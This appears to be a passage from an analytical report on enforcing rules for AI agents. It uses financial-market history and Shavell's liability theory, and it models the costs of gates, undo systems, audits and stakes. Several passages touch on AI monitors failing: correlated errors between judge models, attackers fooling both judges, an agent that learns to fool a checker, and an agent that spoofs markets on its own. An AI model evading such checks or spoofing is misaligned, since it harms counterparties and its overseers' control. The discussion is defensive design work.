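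In the "flash crash" on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Some shares traded at a penny or at $100,000 because most buyers and sellers had withdrawn, leaving only orders at those prices. The SEC and the US futures regulator later counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% higher or lower than moments earlier. The exchanges cancelled these trades.

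The exchanges therefore cancelled a purchase made at 61% below the earlier price but let one at 59% below stand. They chose the 60% threshold only after the crash, so traders couldn't have known it at the time. This uncertainty can make a crash worse. Suppose a fund buys a share for $10 during the crash and sells it for $30 as the price recovers. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the fund has sold a share it doesn't own and may have to buy one for $40. A fund that expects this may decide not to buy during a crash, when buyers are most needed.

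Exchanges responded in September 2010 by setting thresholds in advance for canceling trades. For an event affecting 20 or more stocks, they would normally cancel only trades at least 30% away from a reference price. Traders could then rely on trades closer to that price being left in place.

The new rule determined how much of Knight's mistake the exchanges would undo. According to the SEC, Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 10% in 37 stocks, but few of its trades reached the 30% threshold. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, and the SEC refused Knight's request to cancel more. Knight had to sell the other positions at a loss. Cancelling all the trades would have meant taking shares and money from thousands of traders who had accepted Knight's prices in good faith.

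Since 2013, price bands have prevented most such trades. Refusing an order is easier on everyone than cancelling the trade later, because the trader hasn't yet relied on it.

### The consolidated audit trail

Investigators took almost five months to publish their full report on the flash crash, partly because each exchange kept its own records. Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single database of every order in US shares and share options. It adopted a rule requiring it in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. In July 2024, 14 years after the proposal, the exchanges reported that the system was fully in place.

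The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the database works. Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker sends the order to a second firm, which sends an order for 600 shares to one exchange and an order for 400 to another, then cancels the order for 400. Each firm reports its own step with an identifier that matches the next firm's report. The database links the reports in a chain and gives the chain one number, so an investigator can follow the order from the customer to the trade or cancellation. An audit of several AI agents that pass work to one another would need to link their records in the same way.

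Such a chain works only if the firms' clocks agree. The SEC proposed in November 2026 that firms keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, check them throughout the trading day, and store the results for at least three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Exact times would also have helped investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

In 2016 the SEC expected the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, partly because the plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year and the system received 154 trillion in 2024. At that volume, $248 million is about $1.60 per million records. Recording each action is very cheap, but automated traders produce so many actions that the total is still large. After the SEC dropped some requirements, the budget for 2026 fell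 to about $156 million.

The exchanges and brokers have also fought over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a funding plan that let the exchanges pass all of their costs on to brokers while keeping control of the system (National Law Review, *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?*, 2025). The court's objection is sensible, because exchanges that can pass on all of their costs have little reason to keep them down.

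On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed running the audit trail itself, with money from Congress (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). Exchanges and brokers would still have to report much the same data. Several exchanges and the brokers' trade association support public funding, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027. The SEC's chairman wrote in an August 2026 letter that the change would probably not be complete until late 2027 (Atkins, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026).

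The other dispute is about privacy. The original plan would have stored customers' names, addresses and social security numbers. Critics feared government surveillance and data theft, and the head of one trade association called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC removed these details in stages and made the change permanent in January 2026. The database can still give each customer a code that stays the same across brokers. An investigator can use the code to follow a suspicious pattern and then ask the broker for the customer's name.

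A register of AI agents could work the same way, leaving each operator's name with the company that checked it. This would protect privacy only if the company refused to disclose names without a proper reason.

### Punishing spoofers

The audit trail is especially useful against spoofing, in which a trader places orders that they intend to cancel. Suppose a stock is trading at $10.00. A trader offers a few shares for sale at $10.02 and then places very large orders to buy at $9.99. Other traders' programs detect what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. Once someone has paid $10.02, the trader cancels the large orders.

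A record of completed trades would contain only the small sale, which looks innocent. The SEC notes that its older system for requesting trading records has this limitation, and that investigators use the audit trail to find changed or cancelled orders.

A gate can't easily block spoofing, because traders cancel most orders for legitimate reasons. What makes a cancelled order illegal is the trader's intention when placing it. The US banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010, and regulators there have since used fines, trading bans and prison:

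| Offender | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Michael Coscia, a trader in New Jersey | $2.8 million and a one-year ban (2013), then three years in prison (2016) |
| Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in London | About $38 million and a permanent ban (2016), then a year of home detention (2020) |
| The bank JPMorgan | $920 million (2020) |

Coscia had made about $1.4 million in under three months. The $2.8 million was twice that, so by Becker's condition it would deter only a trader who expected at least a 50% chance of getting caught. A trader can't treat a ban or prison as a business cost. But these penalties work better against Coscia than they would against an AI agent, because a person can't return to the market as somebody else.

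Proving intent could be harder when an AI agent does the trading. At Coscia's trial, the programmer who wrote the trading software testified that Coscia had wanted it to act like a decoy. If an operator tells an agent only to make money and it starts spoofing on its own, there may be no such instruction for a prosecutor to quote, and the agent's written reasoning might not contain a plan either. A rule based on the pattern of orders would be easier to enforce, though it would also catch some honest traders.

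### Which lessons carry over to AI agents?

Financial regulators start with an advantage because many market participants have to identify themselves. Brokers need a licence. FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, points on its *Market Access Rule* page to a requirement that people who design or significantly change trading algorithms register as well. Anyone who trades at least $20 million of shares in a day has to register with the SEC and give an identification number to every broker they use. An anonymous operator running an AI agent with a rented model and a new email address has no such licence or registration.

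Brokers also have to hold capital, which is the usual answer to the judgment-proof problem. Knight survived its loss only because investors put in $400 million within days, but it paid the people it had traded with. If a start-up with $2,000 had made the same mistake, its trading partners or its broker would have borne the loss.

Orders are also easy to check. Each one states the share, quantity, price, and whether the trader wants to buy or sell, so a program can compare it exactly with a limit. Payments are similar, but emails and code changes have no such format.

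Finally, every order in a financial market has to pass through a broker or an exchange before it becomes a trade, but an agent with a web browser can act on thousands of websites that have no common owner and share no records. The agent's operator can add a check that its actions must pass first, but regulators can't count on operators to do so. Banks and card companies are the closest equivalent to an exchange, because they can refuse a payment no matter what software requested it.

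Knight failed despite all these advantages, which suggests some lessons that don't depend on them. A limit has to be able to stop an action, and the check has to come after the last component that can go wrong. Staff need to know in advance who may disconnect a system and when. An operator with a single agent could do all of this without a regulator's help.

### What regulators have said about AI agents

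Financial regulators have so far mostly applied existing rules to AI agents. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned brokers about agents that act without human approval or exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and noted that long chains of steps can be hard to audit. A year later, FINRA again asked firms to tighten their controls on AI (Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026). Democratic members of a House committee have asked the SEC about agents that trade for ordinary investors, and their concerns included the accountability of AI developers (Law360, *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*).

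The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations for agentic AI in financial services on 24 November 2026. According to Albu (*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026), its main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange loans or make investments at speed and scale. Financial firms that use such agents remain responsible for meeting their regulatory obligations, as do their senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

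The FCA's guidance also covers technology companies and social media platforms. Some of their products may need authorisation from launch, while others may come under regulation later as they gain new abilities. A company that adds payments to a general-purpose assistant could therefore need a licence. Some AI agents would then have an identified, regulated company behind them, as automated traders already do, but an agent that only sends emails or edits files would usually remain outside financial regulation.

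## Which mechanism suits which action?

Stock markets can use several mechanisms at once because every order passes through a broker or an exchange. Someone dealing with AI agents usually has fewer options, and each mechanism has requirements that may not be met.

| Mechanism | What it requires someone to know | Whom or what it must reach | Speed | Typical failure | Who pays for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
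| Prevention | Whether the proposed action breaks a rule | Every route by which the agent can act | Before the action | An unguarded route or a wrong rule | Victims of misses, users whose work it blocks |
| Reversal | The earlier state, and that something went wrong | The affected system | Minutes to days | Someone has already relied on the change | People whose later work it erases |
| Penalty | Who was responsible | Someone with money and control over the agent | Usually months or years | The offender escapes detection or can't pay | Victims, or an innocent payer |
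| Exclusion | Which identity broke the rule | Every service that accepts the agent | Seconds to hours | The agent returns under a new name | Honest agents and their customers |
| Audit | What happened, and on whose authority | Complete, unaltered records | Days to months | Missing or false records | Victims, or a wrongly blamed operator |
| Reputation | How the agent treated others | Future trading partners | Weeks to months | Fake ratings and false reports | Honest agents, and the next customer |

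The choice of mechanism depends partly on who is making it. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a firm using another company's agent service may get logs but no way to step in before an action. Such a firm can audit the agent's actions but can't prevent them.

The choice between prevention and remedies after the event also affects who pays first. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that companies initially bear the cost of prevention and typically pass it on to customers. With remedies after the event, victims bear the harm first and then must seek compensation. If an agent wrongly takes $40 from each of 10,000 people, the losses total $400,000, but hardly any of the victims will hire a lawyer to recover $40.

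### Shavell's four tests

Lawmakers face a similar choice between setting safety rules in advance and making people pay for harm afterwards. For an AI agent, a rule might require a gate on every payment tool. Under liability, the operator would decide whether to install one, but would have to pay for unauthorised transfers. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two approaches using four tests.

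**Who knows more about the risk?** Liability works better when the people creating a risk understand it better than a regulator does. An operator knows which tools and data its agent can use, but may know little about how the underlying model behaves. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that making operators liable for AI errors can be desirable only if liability leads them to monitor the system.

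**Can the injurer pay?** Rules set in advance work better than penalties imposed afterward when the harm could exceed the injurer's assets, as when a dam collapses. Many operators could cause more harm than they can pay for, and so could the largest developers if the accident is bad enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this problem in practice.

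**Is a lawsuit likely?** Liability is weak when victims can't trace the harm, or when each loses too little to sue. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan gives the example of a cyberattack using an AI model. The developer may have a log if the attacker used its servers, but victims have much less evidence if the attacker ran a downloaded copy. Liability could therefore give a developer a reason to publish its model's weights for download, even though this makes misuse harder to prevent.

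Administrative costs favour liability, because courts have work to do only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike. The advantage is probably smaller for AI agents than for factories, because software can check each action very cheaply. A regulator would still need to test the gates, since a limit like Knight Capital's, which couldn't stop an order, is useless.

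Under these tests, liability suits a large company whose assistant sometimes overpays suppliers, because the company knows its own systems and can pay damages, and bank records show the loss. Advance rules are a better fit for a start-up with $2,000 whose agent could delete thousands of customers' files.

### Using rules and liability together

Regulation and liability often work best together. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows this mathematically. A regulator who can't measure each party's risk has to set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability gives more dangerous parties a reason to take more care, but they still take too little if they might not have to pay in full for the harm they cause. When both are used, the regulator can set a lower standard and rely on liability to push the more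 dangerous parties above it.

In Shavell's numerical example, an accident does between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on who causes it. If the regulator relies on a standard alone, the best standard requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care, which is the right amount for someone who could do the average harm of $55,000.

| Each party's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better method if used alone | Best standard alongside liability |
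|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the last row, liability adds nothing because it is too weak a threat to make anyone spend more than the standard requires. At the other extreme, if victims always sued and injurers could always pay, the best standard would be zero.

By this reasoning, the law could require every agent that moves money to have a few basic controls, such as a payment cap and a protected log. Liability would then encourage operators with more at stake to add further controls, provided they could pay damages.

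In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that courts' mistakes can discourage firms from doing useful things, and that meeting a safety standard should sometimes protect a firm from liability completely and sometimes only reduce its penalties. Complete protection seems premature for AI agents, because nobody yet knows which standards work well enough.

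Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers need rules set in advance as well as liability, partly because a developer that already faces a claim larger than its assets might take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### The payment assistant in numbers

An operator can compare mechanisms by adding the cost of using each one to the cost of the harm that remains. In an invented example, the assistant sends 10,000 emails and payments a month, and 10 of them break a rule and cost the operator $2,000 each. With no enforcement, the operator loses $20,000 a month.

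- **A gate** misses 10% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of permitted actions. The one violation it misses costs $2,000. It also wrongly blocks about 200 actions, and sorting out each one costs $5, or $1,000 in all. The total is about $3,000.
- **An undo system** catches 70% of violations in time and restores 80% of the harm, at $100 per recovery. It recovers $1,600 on each of seven violations and costs $700 to use, so the total is $9,500.
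- **With both**, the gate lets one violation through, and the undo system cuts its average cost from $2,000 to $950. Adding $1,000 for false blocks gives a total of about $1,950.

The undo system saves $10,500 a month by itself but only $1,050 once the gate is in place. If it cost $2,000 a month to maintain, it would be worth having only without the gate.

Penalties, exclusion and reputation are harder to include because they mainly change how many violations happen. If the threat of a fine led the operator to fix a fault and halve the violations, the total with the gate alone would fall from $3,000 to $2,000. But results from the experiments on sanctions varied too much for an operator to assume any particular reduction.

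### When one loss is irreversible

Now suppose one of the ten violations is an email that reveals a trade secret. It does $2 million of harm, and nobody can undo it. The other nine still cost $2,000 each.

| Enforcement | Average monthly cost before | Average monthly cost with the $2 million email |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $2,018,000 |
| Undo | $9,500 | $2,008,550 |
| Gate | $3,000 | $202,800 |
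| Gate and undo | $1,950 | $201,855 |
| Block everything | $49,950 | $49,950 |

The undo system now saves less than 1% of the cost, down from about half, and blocking everything, previously the worst choice, becomes the cheapest. That result shouldn't be taken literally, because blocking everything also means the assistant does no work, as Kaptein and colleagues note. The $5 cost also assumes someone can quickly sort out each blocked action, which wouldn't be true of all 10,000.

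The averages also don't show the risk of ruin. In nine months out of ten, the gate stops the email and the operator loses a few thousand dollars, but in the tenth the operator loses $2 million. That loss would put a small company out of business, so the company would not benefit from the long-run average.

The operator would do better to set a different threshold for each kind of action. If a false block costs $5, blocking an action that could do $2,000 of harm is worthwhile when the chance of a violation is above about 1 in 400. With the undo system in place, that threshold rises to about 1 in 190, so the gate can allow more actions. For the email that could do $2 million of harm, the threshold is 1 in 400,000. Few judges can estimate such small chances, so the operator should treat every email of that kind as dangerous.

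Suppose 100 of the month's actions could reveal the secret, and a person reviews each one that passes the gate, at $20 per review. The reviews cost at most $2,000. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but even a reviewer with that refusal rate would prevent about $27,000 of harm a month on average. If the assistant can do its job without the secret, removing its access would prevent all of the harm.

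### How mechanisms help and hinder one another

Audits support penalties because an auditor can establish who broke a rule. A gate can make audits easier. Kaptein and colleagues require a gate's policy to give the same answer whenever it receives the same information, so that an auditor can rerun a decision and confirm it. The auditor's findings can go into the checks an agent must pass before its next task.

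Audits are slow, however, so an operator may need to restrict a suspect agent before the audit is finished. Idowu and colleagues describe a "soft exclusion" that keeps the agent running but limits it to a few trading partners or low-value work, under closer supervision. If the suspicion is wrong, this does less damage than a ban.

Delaying actions makes undo more effective. Suppose holding each of the assistant's actions for a day raises the share of violations caught in time from 70% to 95%. Without a gate, the original monthly cost falls from $9,500 to $5,750, so the delay is worthwhile if it costs less than about 37 cents per action. Delay helps even more with the $2 million email, because someone can cancel it before it goes out.

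A stake can support reputation. In the example based on the model by Gatta and colleagues, cheating became more attractive as the business grew. Without a stake, when the agent handles $10,000 a week, staying honest is worth $6,000 and cheating $6,850. With a stake equal to 30% of the money handled, honesty is worth $5,100 and cheating $3,850, and the advantage of honesty grows with the business. This works only if the stake is cheap to lock up. For this agent, a larger stake weakens reputation once locking it up costs more than 10% of its value a week.

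Penalties can also make audits harder by discouraging honest reporting. Suppose an operator discovers that its agent has leaked data. The fine is $50,000, and there is a 10% chance that anyone else will find out. Reporting the leak costs $50,000, while hiding it costs $5,000 on average. Doubling the fine widens the gap from $45,000 to $90,000. Reporting becomes cheaper only if the fine for a hidden leak is more than ten times the fine for a reported one.

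Ramakrishnan expects liability to have this effect on AI developers. A company that finds a danger through testing creates evidence that it knew about it, which can lead to punitive damages. One proposed remedy is to charge extra damages when a developer failed to look for or disclose the harm. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough, which is another reason for the advance rules.

### When layers share a model

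The total of $1,950 with both a gate and an undo system assumes that the undo system catches 70% of the violations the gate misses. If one model does both jobs and overlooks the same violations in both, the undo system catches none of them, and the total goes back up to $3,000.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

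joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges that miss 10% and 5% of violations both check the $2 million email:

| Relationship between their errors | Both miss it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | $10,000 |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 2.1% | $43,000 |
| The better judge's misses are all shared | 5% | $100,000 |

The middle row uses the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' written answers. They tested 15 open-weight models on fixed factual claims, so the correlation could differ for tool calls, especially if an attacker is trying to fool both judges.

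Using models from different developers does little to prevent shared mistakes. With one method of reading the models' internal states, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The accuracy of each model mattered more than whether their families differed. But more accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

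A second review by a different model can still find problems that a second review by the same model would miss. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the findings of two reviews overlapped by 52% when the same model did both, and by 37% to 46% when different models did them. A model-based judge is probably better paired with a check that doesn't use a model, such as a running total of payments.

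Many of these combinations are untested. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a reputation score might catch an agent that has learned to fool a checker, but also that adding mechanisms might give attackers more to exploit.

### A decision sequence

An operator can choose mechanisms for each kind of action by asking four questions in order. Whatever the answers, the operator should keep a log that the agent can't alter.

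1. **Can the operator undo the action before anyone relies on it?** If so, it can usually let the agent act, save the earlier state and check the result soon afterwards. If not, it should find out whether a short delay would make the action reversible.
2. **Can a program check the rule exactly?** If so, a gate is worth using even for small harms, because it is cheap and makes few mistakes. If the rule requires judgement, the operator has to accept some misses and false blocks.
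3. **How much harm could one violation do?** For small harms, a permissive judge and an audit of a sample may be enough. For a harm that the operator couldn't survive, it should withhold the tool or the data, or require approval from someone who doesn't rely on the same model as the gate.
4. **Who could pay for the harm that remains?** A penalty or a contract can work against an identifiable company with enough assets. If there is no such company, the operator needs a deposit or insurance before the work starts, or should limit what the other party's agent can reach.

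Applied to four common actions, the questions give these results:

| Action | Reversible? | Exact check? | Possible harm | Who could pay | Suitable mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a private file | Yes | Rarely | Usually small | The operator | Saved versions and sample checks |
| Pay a regular supplier $100 | Only with the supplier's help | Yes, for a cap | Small | The operator | A gate, then a request for a refund |
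| Email a customer's medical records | No | Only for the list of recipients | Large | The operator, up to its assets | Withheld data, a strict gate and human approval |
| Hire an unknown agent to tidy a database | Yes, with a separate backup | Rarely | Large without a backup | Perhaps nobody | Work on a copy, with payment in escrow |

The unknown agent might have an excellent rating, but the operator doesn't need to trust it. If the agent ruins the copy, the operator deletes it and gets its money back from escrow. The copy should leave out customers' personal data, because the operator can't take back anything the agent has already sent to its owner.
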